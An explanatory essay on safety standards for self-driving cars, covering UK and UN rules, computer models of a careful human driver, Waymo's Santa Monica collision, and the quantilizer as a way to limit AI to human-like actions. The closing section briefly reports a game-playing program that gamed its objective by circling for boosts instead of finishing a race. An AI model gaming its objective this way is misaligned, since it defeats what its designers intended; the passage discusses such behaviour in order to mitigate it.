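Scholars disagree about whether reasonable care is only a matter of costs and benefits. Supporters of this view can point out that every precaution has a cost and that somebody has to decide how many are enough. Opponents object that, under the formula, many people's convenience can outweigh one person's safety. If the driver has 50 people on a bus, slowing down costs them £1 in total, more than the expected loss of 30p. Under the formula, the driver may then pass the van at full speed, although the pedestrian is in as much danger as before. Putting a higher value on injuries would not remove the objection, because enough passengers could always outweigh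 it.

Research on how ordinary people judge negligence suggests that they don't apply Hand's formula even when they have all the figures. They give more weight to the probability and severity of the harm than to the burden of preventing it, and they rely heavily on what people customarily do. A robot that followed the formula exactly could therefore still seem careless to a jury.

Some legal scholars have proposed applying negligence standards directly to automated driving. Under this proposal, the manufacturer would have to pay if a careful human driver would have avoided the crash. A victim would mainly have to show how the car drove, whereas claims about faulty products often depend on whether the design was defective, which may require experts to examine the software. The court would still need to know what a careful driver would have done.

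### Three standards for a robot driver

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three safety standards they considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
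- safer overall than the average human driver

An invented population of 1,000 people who all drive the same distance shows how much these standards can differ:

| Type of driver | Number of drivers | Crashes they cause per year | Crashes per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent | 600 | 6 | 1 |
| Sometimes careless | 300 | 18 | 6 |
| Drunk, distracted or reckless | 100 | 26 | 26 |
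| All drivers | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |

The average is 5 crashes per 100 drivers, but most drivers crash much less often than that, because the worst tenth cause over half of the crashes. A fleet that caused 4 crashes per 100 robots would be safer than the average driver but four times as dangerous as a careful one. Replacing all 1,000 drivers with robots from this fleet would reduce crashes from 50 to 40, but replacing only the 600 careful drivers would increase the crashes on their journeys from 6 to 24.

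To match a careful and competent driver, a fleet could cause no more than 1 crash per 100 robots. A driver who never causes a crash sets a higher standard, since even careful people occasionally make mistakes. It is hard to establish from a short record that a fleet meets this higher standard. If nobody in the table caused more than one crash, 950 of the 1,000 drivers had a clean record that year, including 74 of the 100 worst.

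Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to adopt. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

### The Automated Vehicles Act and the draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Before authorising a self-driving vehicle, the transport secretary must consider whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without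 those vehicles.

A robot could meet the first aim without contributing to the second. If robots as safe as careful drivers replaced only the careful drivers in the table, the number of crashes would not change.

The Department for Transport published its draft principles on 17 June 2026. They set the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, the lowest that the Act allows. Ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. For example, it should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards in good time, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

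The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. A fair benchmark is also hard to find, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

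The objection about small trials is strong. Suppose a company runs a pilot with 20 robots that drive as much as the people in the table. Together, the robots have an 82% chance of causing no crashes in a year if they are as safe as careful drivers, and a 37% chance if they are only as safe as average drivers. A year without causing a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the robots are as safe as careful drivers.

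An examiner can test behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale. The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible for common situations, but a vehicle could pass every test and still have a rare fault that causes a serious crash. The principles also leave many judgements open, such as whether a robot may turn across oncoming traffic into a four-second gap, which a few human drivers accept and most refuse.

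### Who counts as careful and competent

A year earlier, the department had asked for help defining the standard. It published a summary of the 80 responses under the same title, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Respondents mentioned driving smoothly, anticipating hazards, obeying the law and being considerate to others, but the department concluded in its consultation paper that no clear definition had emerged. A few respondents doubted that one was possible, because British case law sets no absolute standard even for careless or dangerous driving.

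The draft comes closest to describing the reference driver in its rules for comparisons. Any human data used to judge a vehicle must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This excludes drunk drivers and those doing 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but not sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers who are bad at judging gaps.

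The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for cars that steer themselves within a lane. A careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A regulator could find such people and watch them drive, though they would presumably be much better than most drivers who never have a crash.

The public is also unsure what "careful and competent" means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most people in the groups of drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One participant put the share at 50%, while others thought the standard should mean the best 5% of drivers.

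The share of participants who called the standard a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Much of the change seems to have come from a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving. People may therefore accept the standard once somebody explains that it is a high one, but the result is weak evidence of what they would think of the phrase on its own. The sample was small and not representative of the country.

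When participants applied the standard to road incidents the researchers described, they rarely accepted any excuse and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. They came close to requiring a driver who never causes an accident, which is stricter than the standard the department proposes.

The consultation closed in September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Clinch and Chamberlayne's *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* describes a law firm's more critical response. The firm argued that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek to" minimise it, and that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than matching a careful driver.

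The government has not yet announced an outcome. techUK, a trade association that had already submitted its response, notes in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. The minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the text in 2027.

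### The United Nations rules

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It voted on the same rules twice, once under each of two agreements with different groups of member countries. Countries in the 1958 agreement adopted the rules unanimously, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. A vehicle approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

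The rules are not yet in force. An official of the working group behind them told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and adds that Canada must pass its own regulations before the rules bind anyone there.

The Department for Transport quotes the main safety clause from the version before the vote. The clause requires a system, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The rules also require the system to pose no unreasonable risk.

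Both phrases leave a lot to interpretation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single measure of performance. The manufacturer must therefore argue that its vehicle matches a careful driver, and the authority must decide whether the argument is convincing. An older United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, is more specific and includes computer models of a driver.

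*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new rules as the beginning of a framework that will have to evolve, so approval under them doesn't settle safety for good.

### Whether the standard is too low

Many people think a machine should do better than a careful human, because robots don't tire, drink or look at their phones, and they can watch every direction at once. Robots that only matched careful drivers would still prevent many crashes, because many involve people who were not driving carefully. In the invented population, such robots would cut crashes by 80% if they replaced every driver. Some respondents to the Department for Transport therefore overstated the problem when they said that matching careful drivers would amount to accepting the present number of deaths.

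A better version of the objection is that the standard may be too easy for the best companies. The department cites Waymo's finding that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If careful drivers were only 80% safer than average, which is an invented figure, Waymo would already have passed them, and the standard would give it no reason to improve. The department warns, however, that Waymo's results come from one company's cars on American roads.

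One of the department's reasons for not setting a higher standard is that nobody has defined one or agreed on how to measure it. This is a weak reason to prefer the proposed standard, which has no clear definition either. When respondents described driving that was better than careful and competent, many listed the same behaviours that others had listed for careful and competent driving.

The department also argues that a higher standard would add to the requirements in the United Nations rules and so delay the benefits of automated vehicles. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and which drivers the robots would replace. Suppose a stricter standard would halve the robots' crashes, from 10 a year to 5, but delay their introduction by two years. If the robots replaced all 1,000 drivers in the table, the delay would lead to 80 extra crashes, and the stricter standard would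 take 16 years to prevent that many. If they replaced only the careful drivers, the delay would lead to no extra crashes, because robots at the lower standard would be no safer than the people they replaced.

This calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting, since no country will replace all its drivers at once. It also leaves out the possibility that vehicles approved under the lower standard would improve after launch, which would be a reason to start early. A reasonable compromise would be to authorise vehicles at the proposed level and raise that level on a published schedule. Some respondents suggested reassessing the standard regularly, and the Act already allows one higher than careful human driving.

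### Human limits and machine errors

A human standard can excuse a robot for human limits it doesn't have. Some respondents noted that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and react. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time and, braking at 6 m/s², needs about 38 metres in total to stop. With the same braking, a robot that reacts in half a second needs about 23 metres.

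Suppose a child runs out 30 metres ahead of a robot. The robot could react in half a second, but badly written software makes it take 1.6 seconds, and it hits the child at about 36 km/h. A careful human would have done the same, so the robot has met the standard, even though better software would have prevented the collision.

In negligence cases, courts already adjust the standard of care for disabled people and for professionals. They could likewise compare the robot with a careful driver who had the same sensors and reaction time, and who would therefore have stopped before reaching the child.

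A manufacturer that fitted cheap cameras might claim in its defence that its robot drove as carefully as anyone could with such poor eyesight. Courts do not let people use a disability as an excuse for attempting something beyond their abilities, and regulators could take the same view of robots. A robot whose cameras work badly in fog should slow down or stay parked. Ordinary human ability would then be the minimum, and courts would expect more of a robot with better equipment.

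If better equipment means a stricter standard, a company might avoid installing it. A regulator could prevent this by asking what a careful driver could do with the equipment reasonably available to manufacturers, whether or not the car has it. The standard would then rise as technology improved, which would help safety but make it harder for companies to know in advance what they must achieve.

Robots also make mistakes that no attentive person would make. Respondents pointed out that a robot may be consistently wrong in a certain kind of situation, or fail to detect that it has misinterpreted what is happening. A non-driver in Leicester argued in the workshops for some leniency, because people accept that human drivers occasionally have accidents. Suppose robots replace the whole invented population and cause 10 crashes a year instead of 50, but 5 of the 10 are of a kind that no careful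 human would cause. A regulator who banned the robots because of those 5 would raise the total back to 50.

A good overall safety record is a good reason to allow the robots on the road, but it does not excuse their manufacturer. A person hit by a robot that failed to recognise her has the same injuries whether or not the fleet prevented crashes elsewhere. The regulator can authorise a fleet because of its overall record, while courts make the manufacturer pay for each crash that a careful driver would have avoided. The manufacturer then has a financial reason to fix the fault.

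A machine's errors are also less varied than people's. When one person misjudges a junction, other drivers may still judge it correctly, but a software fault can repeat the same mistake in every car in the fleet. Some respondents worried that sensors might miss children because they are short, or fail to identify wheelchair users. The overall safety record could then look good while a small group was in more danger than before. The draft principle against disproportionate risk to any group is meant to prevent this, and a regulator could enforce it only by recording who was injured as well as how many.

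## Computer models of a careful driver and how they compare with real drivers

Engineers compare a robot car with a careful human driver by using a reference driver model, a program that simulates such a driver in the robot's place. They use a simulation because nobody can put a real driver through exactly the same emergency. If the simulated driver avoids a collision that the robot did not, the robot fails the comparison. The result depends on how closely the program matches real careful drivers, which researchers have only recently begun to check.

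### Two simulated drivers in Regulation 157

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes two computer models of a careful driver in Regulation 157, the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping systems. In Europe, cars with these systems must comply with the rule before they may use motorways. The models give guidance on which collisions a competent and careful human could have prevented in three situations: another car cuts into the lane, the car ahead moves aside and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. Both simulated drivers can brake but not steer.

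One program uses fixed thresholds. While a car in the next lane stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, the simulated driver treats its movements as ordinary wandering. Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds. Deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

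Suppose a robot car is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane is doing 20 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and both start in the middle of their lanes. The other car then cuts in fast, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. With the threshold model in the robot's place, events unfold as follows:

| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts to move sideways | 20 m |
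| 0.25 s | It leaves the wandering zone | 17.5 m |
| 0.57 s | It reaches the lane line | 14.3 m |
| 1.13 s | It enters the robot's path | 8.7 m |
| 1.40 s | The simulated driver starts to brake | 6 m |
| 2.00 s | Braking reaches full strength | 0.5 m |
| 2.06 s | The cars collide | 0 m |

The simulated driver hits the other car while still going about 26 km/h faster than it. Once braking starts, the simulated driver needs about 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed. A driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would have had 11 metres and avoided the collision.

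The model handles fast cut-ins badly because its delay is always 1.15 seconds. If the other car drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is only about 10 centimetres over the line when the simulated driver can first brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 40 centimetres into the robot's path.

The other program, the fuzzy safety model, predicts where both cars are heading and can brake as soon as their paths might conflict. It uses fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a score between 0 and 1. One score measures how far the driver is from driving defensively. It sets gentle braking of up to 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². Another score measures how imminent a collision is, and once it rises above zero, the braking can reach 6 m/s².

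### A test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both programs on near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each of the 38 events, a slower car changed lanes abruptly in front of a volunteer, who braked and avoided it. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video. They then removed the volunteer's braking and kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed until the program being tested began to brake and took control. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

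| Compared with the human driver | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a collision | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference when it braked | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The threshold model therefore braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. The events in which it did not brake were harmless, mostly because the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds. Its three collisions all involved cars that moved sideways fast, as in the worked example. Of the human drivers, 63% braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the threshold model did so in only 35% of events.

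The three collisions make up 13% of the 24 events that needed a reaction, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also included only events in which the human had avoided a collision, so the humans were bound to have a perfect record. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only three of the 685 events found in the original database search were crashes.

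The later braking is stronger evidence against the threshold model. The volunteers were not chosen for their skill, and two thirds of the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders. Inexperienced drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. A model of a careful driver that brakes later than these volunteers is hard to call competent. However, the sample leaves out distracted drivers and people who steered instead of braking. SHRP2 researchers also found events partly by looking for hard braking, so they may have missed drivers who failed to react.

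The same argument does not work against the fuzzy safety model, because braking earlier than a group of mostly young drivers does not show that it brakes earlier than a careful driver would. Individual cases are better evidence that it is too cautious. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. According to Olleja and colleagues, a 2022 study of ordinary motorway traffic by Mattas and colleagues found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

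### Why a model can be too careful

If the reference driver brakes too late, robots are excused for collisions that people would have avoided. Olleja and colleagues explain how a reference driver that brakes too early can make the test so strict that a robot is blamed for a collision no careful human could have prevented.

Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the robot, as cars often do, and two seconds later suddenly cuts in. A careful human would ignore the drift and then have too little time to stop. The fuzzy safety model might start braking at the drift. If it braked at 2 m/s² for those two seconds, it would be going 4 m/s slower and be 4 metres further back when the cut-in began. It could then avoid the collision, which would count as preventable in the test.

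A manufacturer could pass such a test by making its cars brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts. This would irritate passengers and force drivers behind to react to unexpected braking. Olleja and colleagues therefore recommend testing reference drivers on crashes as well as on near-crashes and ordinary driving. Only crashes show what people fail to avoid. The researchers also suggest making the simulated driver respond to urgency, for example by accounting for how fast the other car is moving sideways.

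### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo developed its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger. Its response time starts when events first contradict what the driver expected, such as when an oncoming car leaves its lane. Unlike the threshold model, NIEON accounts for urgency by responding faster when a conflict develops faster.

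*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in simulations reconstructed from fatal crashes over a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In each simulation, one of the two replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous action. Across 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions, while NIEON prevented 10 and made five of the others less severe. Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so Waymo's software left less than half as much risk.

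Sixteen conflicts in one city are a small sample, and a few different crashes could have changed the percentages considerably. Still, NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because even careful people occasionally glance at a mirror at the wrong moment. Scanlon and colleagues describe the model as a consistent, always attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

NIEON is a much weaker standard for behaviour before the emergency. In these simulations, it behaves exactly as the robot does until the conflict starts, so both have the same speed and position at that point. This isolates the quality of the robot's reaction, which was the purpose of the study. But if the robot approaches a blind corner too fast, NIEON does too, and the comparison shows only which of them brakes better. If the robot is unusually cautious, NIEON also benefits from that caution. A robot could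 therefore outperform NIEON in every conflict and still get into far more conflicts than a careful human would.

### The collision in Santa Monica

This limitation matters for a claim Waymo made after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and quickly crossed the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

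Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the company's car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model, but it was presumably NIEON, Waymo's established model at the time.

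If the claim is right, the difference is important, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But a quarter of a second could account for the difference. If the car and the simulated human both braked at a constant 8 m/s², the human started about that much later, and with another 0.15 seconds of delay would not have slowed at all before the impact. The 14 mph figure therefore depends on exactly when the model assumes an attentive person would have noticed the child.

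Outsiders can't easily check that assumption. The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Peer review of the model does not verify the claim either, because reviewers of a general method do not check the distances and times that a company later enters for a particular crash.

Even if the figure is correct, it applies to a human who was already driving at 17 mph. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. By Waymo's figures, the square fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before contact. From 15 mph, it would have had to fall by only 15² = 225 for the car to stop, so the car would have stopped short of the child. A lower speed would have helped the simulated human too. Suppose she took one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s². If she hit the child at 14 mph,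 the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. From 13 mph, she would have stopped within about 7.9 metres, before reaching the child.

These calculations assume that the child would have appeared at the same distance ahead. They do not show that 17 mph was too fast. The speed limit there was 25 mph, although the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier, according to the NTSB. But a careful driver passing a line of stopped cars outside a school might well have driven more slowly than the law required, and a model that uses the robot's speed can't show whether she would have.

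The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation that includes this question. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during the school drop-off. The agency planned to examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution, how the software is meant to behave near schools, and whether it keeps to speed limits there. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its account in March. Neither agency's account compares the car with a simulated human driver.

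### A driver who tries to avoid surprise

In June 2026 Waymo announced a more ambitious model, the Reference Driver, built with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says that NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while the Reference Driver also predicts what the person would do and how they would adjust as the situation changed. It doesn't need people to label each scene by hand, so Waymo could use it on thousands of situations.

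*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model based on active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which living things act to minimise surprise. Surprise here covers unwelcome observations as well as unexpected ones. A fish expects and prefers to be in water, and a driver expects and prefers to stay in her lane, keep up her speed and not hit anything.

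For each plan, the program estimates two quantities. Pragmatic value measures how well the likely results would match the driver's preferences, which also include avoiding harsh braking, keeping a safety margin and making any unavoidable impact less severe. Epistemic value measures how much the driver would learn by following the plan. The simulated driver looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

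expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

In the collision tests, removing the epistemic part of the model made almost no difference, because drivers could do little to find out what the other car would do. Without that part, the model is close to a driver who maximises expected utility, but with human limits on what she can perceive, consider and do in time.

At each step, the program first updates the driver's beliefs. The driver sees how large another car looks and how fast its image is growing, but can't detect very slow growth. A set of samples represents where the other car might be and how it might be moving. The program moves each sample forward in time with some random variation, which produces a spread of possible futures. It favours those in which other people obey the rules, since otherwise the driver would brake for every car in the next lane. Once another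 car starts to break a rule, the program allows for further violations.

The program then measures how bad the current plan looks and accumulates this as surprise, much as the evidence-accumulation models described earlier accumulate looming. Those models usually trigger a fixed response such as braking, but this one triggers a search for a new plan. The program considers a limited number of combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, and picks the best of them. The simulated driver takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

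In one simulation, two cars were driving at 15 m/s, one and a half seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot, so it began to slow after 1.4 seconds. When the cars were driving faster and closer together, it perceived the braking after only 0.2 seconds and steered as well as braked.

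### How closely the Reference Driver matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of emergency. In one, the car ahead braked. Over 896 simulated runs, the model took longer to respond when the car ahead was farther away, much as in a large review of earlier experiments, and it braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do.

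In the other emergency, an oncoming car steered into the driver's lane at one of three angles. The human data came from a driving simulator in Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers for each angle. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most drivers escaped by steering behind it, towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into the lane, they steered towards the verge. At the middle angle, it headed straight at them and most crashed. The model responded similarly, and crashed in 82% of its runs at the middle angle.

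A third test is better evidence because the researchers did not adjust the model to fit its results. It used an earlier experiment in Canada, in which 52 people drove in a simulator and a car turned right into their lane without giving way. The researchers used only each person's first encounter, since people later began to expect the danger. Like the people, the model usually avoided a car that pulled out from a standstill and often hit one that never stopped. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

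The model also failed to reproduce a pattern seen in Leeds, where people steered sooner when the oncoming car came only partly into the lane, at a shallow angle, than when it crossed steeply. In the shallow-angle case, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times varied less than people's, probably because it simulates one driver with fixed settings. It assumes that other cars will not react to it, and it does not account for rain, darkness or glare. The tests involved only one other vehicle at a time and no pedestrians, so the results do not show how well the model would predict a driver's reaction to a child who runs into the road.

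Removing the human limitations often made the simulated driver safer. It avoided every collision in the Leeds and Canadian scenarios when it predicted the other car's path without random variation, and nearly all the Canadian collisions when it did not assume that others would obey the rules. But some of this success depended on how the scenarios unfolded. If the oncoming car in Leeds had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve might have caused a crash.

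The model crashes where people do, which a psychologist would count as a success but which is awkward for a safety standard. If the reference driver crashes in 82% of runs, a robot that crashed just as often would match it. The people in the simulators were ordinary participants, not selected for skill. Waymo describes the Reference Driver as careful and competent, but the experiments show only that it resembles typical drivers who are paying attention. Even the best human drivers might have crashed at the middle angle in Leeds. Researchers could find out by giving driving examiners the same test.

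Waymo also says that the Reference Driver can show how a competent person anticipates risks and avoids conflicts in the first place. That would remove NIEON's main limitation in the Santa Monica case, but all the published tests begin just before a conflict, at speeds the researchers chose. An earlier model by Engström and colleagues covered driving past obstacles that block the view, but according to Schumann and colleagues, it would have reacted too quickly to sudden events. A convincing test of anticipation would compare the new model's speed past parked cars near a school with the speeds of real careful drivers.

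### When a company builds its own yardstick

Four of the seven researchers behind the Reference Driver work for Waymo, which uses the model to assess its own cars. One of them, Johan Engström, also co-wrote the study of fatal crashes in Chandler. A company that assesses its own cars this way benefits if the simulated human reacts a little late, and it makes many choices that affect how well the simulated human performs. For example, when Schumann and colleagues let their simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate at the middle angle in Leeds fell from 82% to 52%, so the choice of that number helps determine which crashes count as unavoidable.

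There is no sign that Waymo made the simulated human worse than real people. In the Canadian test, when the other car never stopped, the model crashed slightly less often than the participants, about a tenth of whom hit the car without reacting. Waymo also has good reasons to do this research itself, because it has the expertise and the detailed recordings. Publishing its methods lets other researchers find mistakes in them.

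Official adoption doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate either. The threshold model is part of a United Nations regulation, yet it braked later than ordinary drivers. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no source or reason for the model's numbers, and that some of the background comes from the Japanese car makers' association. Car makers benefit from a reference driver that is easy to match, whether one company or a whole industry writes it. Volvo Cars also partly funded Markkula's work on the validation.

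The better safeguard is to separate the people who build the model from those who apply it. A regulator could fix the model's settings before seeing how any company's cars perform, and have an independent laboratory choose the test situations. After a crash, the company would hand over its recordings, and the laboratory would run the comparison. In the Santa Monica case, this would mean publishing when the child first became visible, how far away she was, and the model's assumption about when a human would start to brake.

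Waymo says it is working with regulators and with SAE, an engineering standards body, to reach agreement on how to use models of careful drivers. It has also released the Reference Driver's research code under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including benchmarking in research publications. Academics can therefore look for situations in which the model performs badly, but they would also need the recordings to check Waymo's claims about its own crashes. A rival company would presumably need a different licence to develop its products with the model.

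### One careful driver or many

Even an accurate model of one careful driver leaves out how much careful drivers differ. Suppose five careful drivers are travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears. They take 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 seconds to react, then brake at 6 m/s². The three quickest to react stop in time if the obstacle is 32 metres away, but only the quickest does if it is 28 metres away.

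A reference driver with the median reaction time of 1.1 seconds stops in time when the obstacle is 32 metres away but not when it is 28 metres away. A test that used this driver would therefore treat the collision at 28 metres as unpreventable, although one of the five careful drivers would have prevented it. It would also treat a collision at 32 metres as preventable, although two of the five would have crashed. Nor would the test show how severe some of the collisions were. At 28 metres, the median driver hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h and the slowest to react hits it at about 37 km/h.

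Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the single driver with a range of human behaviour. Their planned model would estimate how widely human speeds, braking and safety margins vary in a given situation, and a developer could check whether a robot's behaviour fell between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles. They had collected over 7.5 million recorded paths of road users by January 2026, mostly to capture this variation.

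However, this range includes careless drivers as well as careful ones. The recordings come from drones, which can show that a driver braked late but not whether she was drunk, looking at her phone or slow to react. If careless drivers make up a tenth of the traffic, the worst tenth of the recorded behaviour may be mostly theirs, and a robot could fall within the central 90% while driving worse than any careful person. To exclude inattentive drivers, researchers would need recordings from inside cars, like those in SHRP2.

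Somebody must also choose where in the range a robot has to fall. In the five-driver example, a collision at 28 metres would be acceptable if robots had to match the median driver, but not if they had to match the fastest. The choice could vary with the likely harm. A regulator might let a robot brake as late as the median careful driver when the worst likely result is a dented bumper, but require it to match the fastest when a child is in the road.

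## Limiting a robot to actions a human might take

A reference driver model is used to judge what a robot did. A designer can also use a human model to restrict the robot's choices to actions a person might take in its place.

Limiting a robot to actions a human might take is appealing when nobody can list all the harms to avoid. A designer who wants a household robot to clear the table quickly may forget to specify that it shouldn't break the plates or take them before guests finish eating. People who clear tables know this, so a robot that did only what they do would mostly avoid these harms too.

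Programs that maximise an incomplete objective often produce results nobody wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit the same boost repeatedly, never finishing the race. Exact imitation of people would prevent this, but the robot would then perform no better than they do. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a compromise, in which a program learns to play a video game as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't.

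### Choosing from the most useful human actions

Jessica Taylor formalised this compromise as the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises it. A quantilizer needs a utility function, a human distribution D that gives the probability that a person would take each action, and a fraction q, which the designer chooses. It keeps the highest-utility actions whose probabilities under D add up to q, then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities.

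Suppose a robot car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and its utility function counts only the time it saves. The human figures here are invented:

| Action | Time saved | Human drivers | Robot at q = 0.5 | Robot at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays behind the cyclist | 0 s | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Overtakes on a long straight | 20 s | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| Overtakes at the first gap in traffic | 30 s | 14% | 28% | 90% |
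| Overtakes on a blind bend | 35 s | 1% | 2% | 10% |

When q is 1, the robot imitates people exactly, and as q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the most useful action that anyone takes. If no human driver drives along the pavement, the robot never does either, however much time that would save.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a human. If Q(a) is the probability that the robot takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm the action does, which is zero or more. Then

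Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The robot's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human's. If the human model does serious harm once in 10,000 decisions, a q of 0.01 allows up to one in 100. The rate gets that high only if all the harmful actions are among the most useful 1%. If harm is unrelated to usefulness, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

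According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves more utility. If a method were more than 1/q times as likely as a human to take some action, it would break the limit whenever that action was the only harmful one. The most useful way to stay within the limit is to make the best actions as likely as the limit allows and never take the others.

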